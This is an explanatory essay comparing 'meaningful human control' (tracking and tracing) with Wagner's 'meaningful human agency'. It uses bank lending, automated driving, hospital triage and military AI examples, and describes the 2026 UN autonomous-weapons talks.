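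The words "in a position to understand" leave some room for abuse, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to mean more by them than that the head of lending has a 200-page manual she has never opened. They doubt that commanders understand autonomous weapons merely because official procedures require it, and cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They also say that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as making it possible to find someone to blame afterwards, and an unopened manual does neither.

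### The human need not be the operator, and the goal need not be good

Neither condition mentions the operator, so the system can track the reasons of designers, legislators or managers, and any of them can also be the person who satisfies tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with accounts that require an operator to start each attack. They still hold that operators have a duty to check whether the system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers should not make such checks unduly difficult.

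A system can also be under meaningful human control while serving a bad goal. Suppose a commander wants the military advantage of an unlawful attack, so she uses a weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon doesn't respond to many morally important facts, but it responds to the ones she cares about and carries out her plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both tracking and tracing as satisfied, and the commander is clearly to blame. In the same way, a bank manager who deliberately builds a program to refuse members of an ethnic minority has it under control. Passing the test shows that the refusals express somebody's reasons and that somebody can answer for them, but not that they are fair.

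### Whose reasons count

A single action can have many reasons behind it, which belong to different people. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering these reasons on a *proximity scale*. *Proximal* reasons are close to the act and usually simple, while *distal* reasons are further away in time and usually more complex. In their example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it to go home, so that she can get to bed early and do well at work the next day.

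The scale also covers reasons that don't belong to the driver. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses it to place individuals and institutions by how close their reasons are to what the vehicle does. A driver's intention to brake is proximal, and a society's concern for road safety is distal. In the loan case, the clerk's intention to confirm a refusal is proximal, the bank's lending policy is more distal, and the legislature's aim of preventing discrimination is more distal still.

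Reasons at different distances can conflict. The clerk may want to clear his queue, while the bank's policy is to examine unusual applications carefully. A system that confirms refusals as fast as possible tracks his proximal reason but not the bank's distal one. An assessor can use the scale to see the conflict, but not to decide which reason should take priority. Santoni de Sio and colleagues regard that as a decision for society, which nobody can settle permanently.

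Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that much of this work is about the wrong kind of reason. Intentions, plans and goals are close to *motivating reasons*, which are the beliefs and desires that lead a person to act. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an act. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative reason.

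Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. Similarly, a bank manager may believe that people who rent their homes are bad borrowers. If this is false, a program that refuses them loans responds to the manager's belief but not to any good reason for refusing.

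This argument complicates the example of the unlawful attack. The weapon responds to the commander's motivating reasons but not to the facts that count against the attack, so on Veluwenkamp's reading it seems to fail tracking. It is therefore hard to maintain both that the weapon is under control and that tracking is about normative reasons.

Veluwenkamp also objects to using tracking to identify who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. On these theories, if a pedestrian's safety is a reason to brake, it is equally the driver's, the designer's and the regulator's reason. A car that brakes for the pedestrian tracks all their reasons, so we can't use tracking to identify which of them controls the car.

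Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them in conflict with many moral theories. They could say that tracking is about motivating reasons, but then they could no longer use guidance control to support it. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to check that the system responds to the right reasons and facts. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option. It also suits an assessor best, because the assessor can test how the bank's decisions respond to reasons and facts without first settling whose reasons they ultimately are.

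### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are still rather abstract for somebody who has to build or inspect a system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four more concrete properties:

1. *An explicit moral domain.* The system has a defined range of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that range.
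2. *Compatible representations.* The people and the AI in the system have appropriate pictures of the situation and of each other, and these fit together.
3. *Responsibility that matches power.* A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. *Links to responsible people.* There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

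The moral domain extends an idea from car engineering. Engineers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where it *ought* to operate. They give the example of a hammer, which can injure a person, although its acceptable use is to drive nails.

One of their two scenarios is a hiring system. Candidates record answers to set questions, and a program uses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to estimate traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. The employer hopes the program will make the company more diverse.

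An assessor could find problems with all four properties here. Nobody has specified the jobs or candidates for which it is acceptable to judge people by their faces. The employer's idea of a creative candidate may have little to do with what the program measures. A recruiter who takes responsibility for the shortlist can move the pass mark but can't correct a score. And there may be no link from the score to a responsible person, because the employer relies on the developers and the developers rely on the employer's evaluations. The program may also fail to track the employer's distal reason, since a program that learns from the present workforce may well prefer people who resemble current employees.

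The properties are useful for deciding which documents to request and where to look for faults. They can't replace a test of how the system behaves, because a company can write down an excellent moral domain and then ignore it.

### How to carry out the test

An assessor can test for meaningful human control in three steps:

1. Name the relevant people and their reasons, and the facts that bear on those reasons.
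2. Vary the facts and the reasons, and see whether the decisions change when they should and stay the same when they should.
3. Look for at least one person who satisfies both parts of tracing.

The proximity scale works as a checklist for the first step. The assessor can write down what the clerk wants from the decision, then move outwards to what the head of lending wants and what the bank's policies and the law require. Because of Veluwenkamp's distinction, the list should also record which facts would justify each of these reasons. If the bank has a policy of refusing renters, for example, the assessor should ask which facts would make that a good policy and whether they are true.

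In the second step, the assessor copies old applications and changes one thing in each copy. Lowering an applicant's income until she can't afford the loan should change a "grant" to a "refuse". Changing her name or postcode should normally make no difference. The assessor should include unusual combinations, such as a high income at an address where most past borrowers defaulted, which are the bank's equivalent of huskies in the snow. Some changes will produce absurd applications, such as a trainee with a director's salary. The assessor should discard these because the program's response to them shows little about how it normally behaves.

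The assessor could also test whether the system responds to changes in the bank's reasons, as well as to changes in the facts. The bank could change its policy in a test copy of the system, for example by counting income from part-time work, and the assessor could check whether the decisions change accordingly. If only the supplier can alter the rule and takes a year to do so, the system responds to the bank's reasons very slowly.

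The test should include the clerk, because tracking is a property of the whole arrangement. If the program confuses two people with the same name and the clerk reliably notices, the bank's decisions may track the facts even though the program's recommendations don't. Fictional applications mixed into the clerk's normal work can test this as well as his competence. It makes sense to record the program's output and the final decision separately, to see which part of the arrangement tracks the facts.

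Kozlovski objects that reasons don't always settle what the decision should be. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan and two applicants with equally good claims. Granting either loan would fit the bank's reasons, so the assessor can't call either result a failure of tracking. The test can still show that the bank never chooses an applicant with a clearly worse claim, and that it chooses between equal applicants according to any new fact that favours one of them, but it can't show that a human reason explains why one applicant got the loan rather than the other. Anyone who thinks a human should make such choices must require that in addition to tracking.

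Tracking also comes in degrees, and the theory doesn't specify how much is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems that are sometimes wrong, and suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot should respond more reliably to a user's distress than a shop robot should. Suryana's doctoral thesis from Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear the words "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

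An assessor should at least choose the highest acceptable failure rate before running the test, and check that the test is large enough to show whether the system exceeds it. If 300 randomly chosen test cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A bank that decides 100,000 similar applications a year could then make up to about 1,000 such errors a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does and how easily the applicant can get it corrected.

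For the third step, the assessor should interview individuals rather than departments. To test the first part of tracing, the assessor could ask each candidate to predict what the program will do with a few difficult applications and to describe how it tends to fail. For the second part, the assessor could ask each candidate who would be responsible if the program wrongly refused 500 people, and compare the answers with contracts and job descriptions. No candidate satisfies tracing if they all name someone else.

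Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood the assistance functions in their cars. This is only the opinion of a small group, but a manufacturer, a dealer and a driving school could each leave that task to the others.

### Attempts to score control

Researchers in Delft have tried to turn the test into numbers, mainly for cars. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, developed an *evaluation cascade* for tracing. The assessor gives each person involved a score on a six-point scale, with a maximum of 5, for each of four aspects:

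- A: exercising operational control over the vehicle
- B: the involvement of a human
- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system
- D: that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

For each of the four aspects, the assessor takes the highest score that anyone achieves. The final result is the lowest of these four scores. The assessor finds it by going through the aspects in order and carrying forward the lowest score so far, so a weakness at one stage limits everything after it.

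In a demonstration, the researchers scored a car that either a human or an automated system can drive. It got 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for understanding the system and 2 for understanding one's moral responsibility. Its final score was therefore 2 out of 5. The low scores show quite clearly where the problem is, but they are subjective, and another assessor might give a 3.

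As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, the cascade also has a more serious flaw, which is that it can miss the case of the programmers and commanders. Suppose both groups get full marks between them for aspects A and B, and the following scores for the other two:

| | C: understands the system | D: understands their responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
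| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The cascade takes the highest score for each aspect separately, so the weapon gets 5 out of 5 for tracing even though no one person has both kinds of understanding. The assessor can avoid this by taking each person's lower score and then the highest of those, which gives 1, as the theory requires.

Tracking has proved harder to score. Calvert and Mecacci wrote equations for a simulated automated vehicle that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that the pair could write equations only for the variables in that situation. They had to describe many other influences in words, such as how a society's values affect the risks it will accept. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still finds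 that the theory gives too little explicit guidance for practical use and that interpretations of it have been diverging. He proposes a general framework that covers the technology and the people at various distances from it.

Other studies simplify the problem by considering only the driver. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides the reasons that a car should track into moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons. For example, if the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way that the driver considers smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of behaviour with questionnaires and interviews. It applies this method to two ways of sharing the driving. In the first, the driver and the automation steer together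 through forces on the controls, and in the second, they hand control back and forth.

Such studies can show whether a car does what its driver wants, but not whether it responds to the reasons of cyclists or legislators, which may matter more when the driver wants to speed. Even the driver's reasons are hard to identify. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary work finding that drivers' intentions don't always match how they drive.

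*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment outside driving, which simulated a hospital during a pandemic. Seven health care professionals assigned patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds and little time. Each round had 16 patients. After a round alone, the participants worked with a simple computer agent in three ways. First, the agent gave advice and the participants decided. Then the agent handled the routine cases and passed the moral dilemmas to the participants, who could change this division. Finally, the agent made every decision according to values the participants had stated in a questionnaire, and they could only watch.

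Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three measures of control: whether people feel in control, whether the team's behaviour complies with ethical guidelines, and whether it complies with the person's own moral values. Their experiment mostly explored the first. None of the three directly tests tracking, because a team can comply with guidelines for the wrong reasons in the cases it encounters, just as the classifier recognised wolves for the wrong reasons.

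The agent's rules allow a more direct check. The agent gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild, and added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each priority in the questionnaire. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. A 50-year-old nurse with average symptoms would get 2.5 points and qualify if the participant gave priority only to people under 60 and to medical staff, but would get 2 points and go to the ward if the participant set no priorities. So the agent responded to the participant's reasons, as far as the questionnaire covered them. But its score left out the patient's general fitness, which affected recovery in the simulation, so it failed to track a relevant fact.

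When two patients had the same score and there was only one bed, the fully autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first. Only the agent in the second arrangement left the choice to the human. Kozlovski's objection is about cases like this, where the questionnaire doesn't determine who should get the bed.

All the participants were uncomfortable when they could only watch, and they didn't feel responsible for the agent's decisions. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system may be out of control if the people in charge don't see its actions as theirs. In the second arrangement, five participants found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the agent's decisions used up beds they needed for their own patients. But everyone went through the arrangements in the same order, and one person missed the second because of technical problems. Seven people are also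 too few for a reliable comparison, and van der Waa and colleagues present the study as exploratory.

The participants felt most in control when the agent only advised them. Yet when its advice differed from their own opinion, many took that as a sign to change their decision. The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, but the participants generally assumed that it represented what doctors would do.

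## How the debate on military AI relates control to agency

Neither tracking nor tracing requires the operator to decide anything. Many people in the weapons debate use "meaningful human control" more strictly, to mean that an operator or commander must personally decide to use force. Control in this stricter sense overlaps a good deal with what Wagner calls agency. More recently, some military AI researchers have argued that agency is the better starting point.

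### Control as a decision by the operator or commander

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out one of the best-known versions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They require three things:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
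3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that fits how armed forces already use weapons. Soldiers have always fired some weapons without seeing exactly what they would hit, so a standard that required perfect knowledge of every target would rule out ordinary artillery as well as autonomous weapons.

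Wagner's note mentions Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) for the campaign group Article 36. They name four conditions for meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard.

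Neither list makes clear how far in advance a person may decide. Suppose a commander knows that an area contains enemy tanks and no other vehicles. She launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target, and sets it to attack any tank it detects in the next two hours. She has made an informed, conscious decision about using the weapon, but she hasn't decided to attack any particular tank. An hour later, farmers may have driven their tractors into the area.

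Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, would not consider her decision enough. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) he argues that nobody may give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a human determines, in every case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. He wants a human to make that decision close to the time of the attack, so the commander would have to decide again when the munition finds a tank. Better sensors would not remove this requirement. A munition that reliably recognised tractors and left them alone would respond to the relevant facts, but no person would have decided to kill the crew of that tank.

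Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini explain what the human is there for. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020) they give the human three roles:

- *Preventing failures*: the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive damage.
- *Bearing accountability*: somebody meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon breaks international law.
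- *Acting as a moral agent*: a being capable of moral judgement takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The first role depends on how well people and machines perform. If tests showed that a program prevented more mistaken attacks than human supervisors did, this reason for having a supervisor would weaken. The third role doesn't depend on performance in this way, because even a very accurate program is not a moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to choose the targets by default, and would allow weaker control only under exceptions that states have agreed on, such as for some purely defensive systems that shoot at incoming munitions.

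Most of these conditions match at least one of Wagner's criteria for agency:

| Condition | Proposed by | Matching criterion in Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, conscious decision | Horowitz and Scharre | Access to information; authority, in part |
| Enough information to judge lawfulness | Horowitz and Scharre | Access to information |
| Design and testing for effective control | Horowitz and Scharre | None, or adaptation at most |
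| Proper training | Horowitz and Scharre | Qualification |
| Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | Roff and Moyes | None, though transparency helps with information |
| Accurate information for the user | Roff and Moyes | Access to information |
| Timely judgement and possible intervention | Roff and Moyes | Time; authority |
| Accountability to a certain standard | Roff and Moyes | Liability, but with a different purpose |
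| Human decision close to each attack | Asaro | Authority |
| Preventing failures | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Time, qualification, information and authority together |
| Bearing accountability | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Liability, but with a different purpose |
| Acting as a moral agent | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Authority, in part |

The largest disagreement is about liability. The writers on weapons want someone to be accountable, while Wagner treats high liability as a warning sign. An operator who is accountable for failures they can't prevent fills the second of Amoroso and Tamburrini's roles, accountability, but not the first, preventing failures.

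None of the four versions includes psychological support for operators or requires them to override the machine regularly. A commander who approves every attack could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre if each approval was informed and conscious, but Wagner would suspect her of rubber-stamping. Wagner doesn't require the technology to be predictable, although an operator who can't predict what a weapon will do will find it hard to decide sensibly whether to use it.

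### Why Bode and colleagues prefer agency

Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues for thinking about agency instead of control in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). By human agency she means the ability to make choices and act. She discusses both weapons and *decision support systems*, which are programs that help military staff analyse intelligence, predict events or choose a course of action, including which targets to attack.

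One of her reasons is that people who talk about control usually focus on whether somebody approves the strike at the end of the process, and pay less attention to the people who chose the data and designed the program. A person added at the end may have only seconds to authorise the use of force, as Bode notes of some air defence operators.

Her other main reason is that "control" suggests a one-way relationship, in which a human uses a machine as a tool. Military planners often assume that they can give each task to whichever of the two does it better, so that the machine's strengths make up for the human's weaknesses. Bode objects that this division of labour creates new weaknesses. For instance, a person who used to search for targets may find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine do it. The machine also affects how people think, through automation bias, which grows stronger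 under stress and time pressure.

Bode therefore describes agency as *distributed* between people and machines. She draws on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that counts objects among the participants in a process, and takes from it the idea that agency lies in the relations between participants. Ways of using a machine fall on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more room for machine agency.

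Suppose a program reduces 10,000 vehicle movements to 20 suspicious ones and an officer chooses which of the 20 to investigate. She makes a real choice, but she never sees the 9,980 movements the program excluded. If the program also ranks the 20 and she has one minute, she will probably choose from the top of the list. An assessor who asked only whether a human made the final choice would miss both effects. Bode suggests that armed forces map such practices and then decide which ones they can accept. A shift towards machine agency may be less of a problem when a program processes data than when it nominates targets.

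Accepting all this doesn't require believing that a program has agency. The officer's choice depends heavily on the program's list, as it would on a junior analyst's, but the program has no intentions and can't answer for the result. Bode acknowledges that international law requires human addressees and that distributed agency adds to worries about responsibility gaps. "Machine agency" is therefore a risky phrase in an investigation, because it could encourage people to blame the machine. The policy brief draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, so it supports the general concern better than it supports any estimate of how much agency people lose.

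Bode (2026) has since presented agency as part of control. In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva in June, she calls human agency an "under-recognized dimension of human judgment and control" and defines it as the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes. She warns of *nominal human control*, in which people seem to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. The idea is very close to Wagner's quasi-automation.

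### What the 2026 toolkit recommends

Bode leads AutoPractices, a research project that worked with 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit of practices that the team collected from them through surveys, interviews and workshops. It defines human agency as three capacities:

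1. To understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in the relevant context.
2. To deliberate and decide on suitable actions in a timely manner.
3. To act in a way that can affect how people use the system.

The toolkit divides a system's life into nine stages, from the period before development to review and retirement. It generally recommends setting boundaries early, keeping people at different stages in contact, training everyone involved, and turning the practices into concrete procedures. Before development, for instance, the people in charge should assess whether routine use would erode human skills, and decide where the system may be used and how much human intervention each level of risk requires. Intervention can include cross-checking the system's outputs, limiting the overall speed of decisions, and overriding or deactivating the system.

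Developers should then record the limitations and biases of the training data, involve users in designing the interface, and give them ways to notice errors. During testing, the organisation should verify that the intended users have the information they need and the power to make lawful decisions. It should use independent audits and not rely too much on vendors' claims. Once the system is in use, staff should log the targeting process and report problems to the people who test the system.

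Of the toolkit's 54 practices, 29 concern the first four stages, which end with testing, and only 6 concern operational command and tactical use. Some participants thought the definition of agency focused on the moment of use, but the AutoPractices Project found that most of their suggestions were about earlier stages. They evidently believed that designers and buyers determine much of what an operator can later do.

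In her June notes, Bode highlights two practices for when a system is in use. Its users should be able to check its outputs against other intelligence, challenge them, and report problems to the people who worked on it earlier. They should also keep consistent records, so that knowledge and concerns reach people up and down the chain of command. A report that a program mistakes fire engines for missile launchers is useful only if it reaches someone who can warn other units or correct the program.

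The toolkit collects informed opinions. The team did not test whether the practices increase agency, and says they are not legal obligations. The toolkit also sets no minimum times or maximum error rates. An organisation could therefore use it to find missing procedures, but would still need something like seeded test cases to check whether its operators can detect and stop a mistake.

### How this concept differs from Wagner's

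The toolkit's three capacities correspond fairly closely to Wagner's criteria of information and qualification, time, and authority. But Wagner's criteria apply to the operator who handles the case, while the AutoPractices definition also applies to developers, testers, commanders and anyone else involved in the system's life. Wagner would say that a designer who sets the threshold for a program's alerts limits the operator's agency, whereas in the toolkit the designer exercises agency too.

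This is useful because it leads an assessor to look for the causes of an operator's weakness in decisions that other people made years earlier. But an organisation could also claim a high level of human agency by pointing to careful designers, thorough testers and well-informed commanders, even though the person who approves each target has ten seconds to do so. To prevent this, the assessor should assess the three capacities separately for each person and never let one person's understanding make up for another's lack of time.

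The AutoPractices definition does not include Wagner's criteria of liability, support and regular use of authority. However, the project does assume that people exercise agency in accordance with the principle of humanity in the laws of war, rather than to commit violations. This is similar to the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require. Wagner's standard covers only the operator, but Bode warns in her 2025 brief that the people on whom force is used may also lose moral agency when machines gain more influence.

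### Whether control already covers agency

Other writers hold that control already includes everything Bode wants, if one looks beyond the person who fires. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) makes this kind of argument by describing how armed forces plan attacks. Analysts study a target, lawyers and commanders assess it, planners choose a weapon, and a pilot may then release a guided bomb without ever seeing what it will hit. The pilot decides very little, but the armed forces still exercise control through the earlier judgements. On this view, autonomy changes where in the process people make judgements, and the right question is whether those judgements together are good enough. Nathan Wood goes further and argues that even a weapon with no human in the loop can be under meaningful human control.

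Bode partly accepts this, noting that the concept of human control has already expanded to cover research, testing, use and evaluation, and that changing the term is one way to convey the same perspective. The toolkit takes its nine stages from a research group that Bode co-chaired at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and that group wrote about human decision-making rather than agency. The practical advice would be much the same whether it was framed as control or agency.

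Her point about people's thinking is harder to capture in a list of stages. Two armed forces might have the same analysts, lawyers and commanders in the same order, and look equally well controlled on an organisation chart, even though everybody in one of them defers to the program. A test of tracking would probably reveal the difference, because that force would fail to respond when the program was wrong. Roff and Moyes's condition of timely judgement might reveal it too. Agency therefore seems more useful as an explanation of why control fails than as a replacement for control.

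But people still disagree about whether an earlier judgement can replace a later one. For an attack on a fixed bunker, a careful decision made the day before may be almost as good as one made a minute before, though planners would still need to check for civilians nearby. For a munition that hunts vehicles for two hours, the facts can change completely. Someone concerned only with avoiding mistakes could therefore allow early decisions wherever the situation is stable. Asaro could not, because he wants a person to judge each use of lethal force, even when the earlier judgement would have been correct.

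### What states had agreed by November 2026

States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have disagreed over similar questions since their first experts' meeting in 2014. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements for a possible international instrument. The group's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bode reads the accompanying measures in the 2026 draft as an attempt to stop human control from becoming nominal, although the draft doesn't state this aim.

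The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. A week later, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. According to his summary, it also calls for measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life and requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

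The word order may matter. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate also referred to "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to judgment. Under that wording, a state could argue that technical limits on a weapon count as control. Delegations had disagreed over the paragraph on the human role. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it, and one delegation argued in a debate transcribed by the United Nations that the concept of human control was necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. The United States sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgment, according to Reuters. Neither the December phrase nor the September one includes the word "meaningful". During the September session, campaigners held an event about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament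 office.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on late changes, and the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability and reliability are part of Roff and Moyes's first condition. Many of AutoPractices' recommendations concern design and development, although the report's measures on the weapon's life may still cover some of them.

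The experts' description of the weapons they were discussing also depends heavily on who chooses the target. Before the group adopted the report, the chair said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system decides what to attack. The description therefore covers a weapon that can be told to attack "tanks" and then choose among them, but the chair's distinction suggests that it may not cover a weapon restricted to a formation that people have already identified.

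States don't agree on what the requirement of control and human judgment adds. Türkiye declared that the requirement creates no new legal standard and doesn't demand constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised in advance. On this reading, the commander who launches a munition for two hours could satisfy the requirement without deciding whether to attack any individual tank. At the meeting where the chair presented the report, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. Austria, responding to the same report, said that humans must always remain in control and warned against a multitude of national interpretations.

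The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of these three could block a treaty.

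The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the missed opportunity and reminded states that 163 of them had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Tanks would generally qualify, but a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed would not. Such limits would reduce what can go wrong between a commander's decision and the attack, even if no operator decides on each target.

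## What each standard requires of the human, compared point by point

States disagree about whether a commander's earlier decision can replace a later one. Under Wagner's standard it can't, because he examines only the operator who handles the case. Under the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven it sometimes can. The two standards differ on several other points too:

| | Meaningful human agency | Meaningful human control |
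|---|---|---|
| Which person the assessor examines | The operator who handles the case | Anyone involved in designing or using the system |
| At what moment | When the operator decides the case | Any time from design to use |
| What the person must know | All the information relevant to this case | What the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may blame or praise them for those effects |
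| What the person must be able to change | The decision in this case | Not necessarily this decision, but the system must respond to the relevant human reasons |
| What the machine must do | Suit the operator and show them the relevant information | Together with the people, produce decisions that change when the relevant reasons or facts change |
| What high liability for the operator shows | A warning sign, if the operator has little power | Very little, unless the operator also understands the system |
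| What the verdict is about | The operator's part in a decision | The whole system |

### Where the differences change the verdict

The choice of person and moment matters most when an operator has almost no time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision avoidance systems, which steer an airliner away from a plane that is dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for instance if the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. An assessor testing for agency would look at those few seconds and probably find that the pilot can't do much.

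For meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also consider the operator's duty to check the system before using it. If a pilot could have checked the system and didn't, responsibility for a collision can trace back to that failure. If the pilot reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors who did their jobs badly, responsibility may trace back to them. The system could therefore be under meaningful human control even though the pilot has little agency during the emergency.

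The same difference arises with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without asking permission for each one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent answers routine messages, schedules meetings and handles dozens of items an hour. There would be little point in having the agent if she approved every message, so she sets rules, values and conditions for when it should refer a message to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises her instructions.

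Nobody has agency in Wagner's sense over a routine reply, because no person handles it. Baum and colleagues argue that the agent's user can still exercise control if the agent responds to her distal reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. Their argument is philosophical, not evidence that current agents reliably follow such instructions, and they discuss the risk that she has only an illusion of control.

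A verdict on a system can also differ from a verdict on one person's case. Suppose two branches of a bank use the same program and lending rules, but one gives its clerks an hour per application and the other gives them ten seconds. Wagner sometimes calls whole systems quasi-automated, but his criteria describe a particular operator doing a particular task, so clerks in the two branches can get different verdicts. An assessor testing for control would normally give one verdict for the whole arrangement.

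An applicant refused at the second branch therefore learns little from being told that the bank's system is under control. If the assessor accepted an error rate of 1%, her refusal could be one of the errors, and perhaps nobody read her application. Conversely, a careful clerk in one branch gives a regulator only weak evidence about 100,000 decisions a year.

### Why neither standard implies the other

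Two invented cases show this. In the first, a bank offers one type of small loan, and the only thing that matters is whether applicants can afford it. The head of lending sets a minimum income and writes a simple program that compares it with verified payslips. She understands the program and accepts responsibility for its decisions. A clerk must press "confirm" before each decision goes out, and his screen has no other button.

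The system is under meaningful human control because its decisions change when they should if the income or the lending rule changes, and because the head of lending satisfies tracing. But the clerk has no agency, because he can't change anything.

In the other case, a clerk has an hour for each application, the complete file, good training and full authority. He understands the program and knows that the bank could rightly blame him for bad decisions. However, he is bored, so he decides every application by tossing a coin. He has agency, since he could decide any application properly, and he overrides the program about half the time. But the system is not under meaningful human control, because his decisions do not depend on what the applicants earn.

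This clerk has meaningful agency by Wagner's criteria even though he lacks fitting intentions, because the criteria describe only what people need in order to use their judgement, and he has all of it. An unused ability to judge well isn't enough for tracking, which depends on what the system would actually do.

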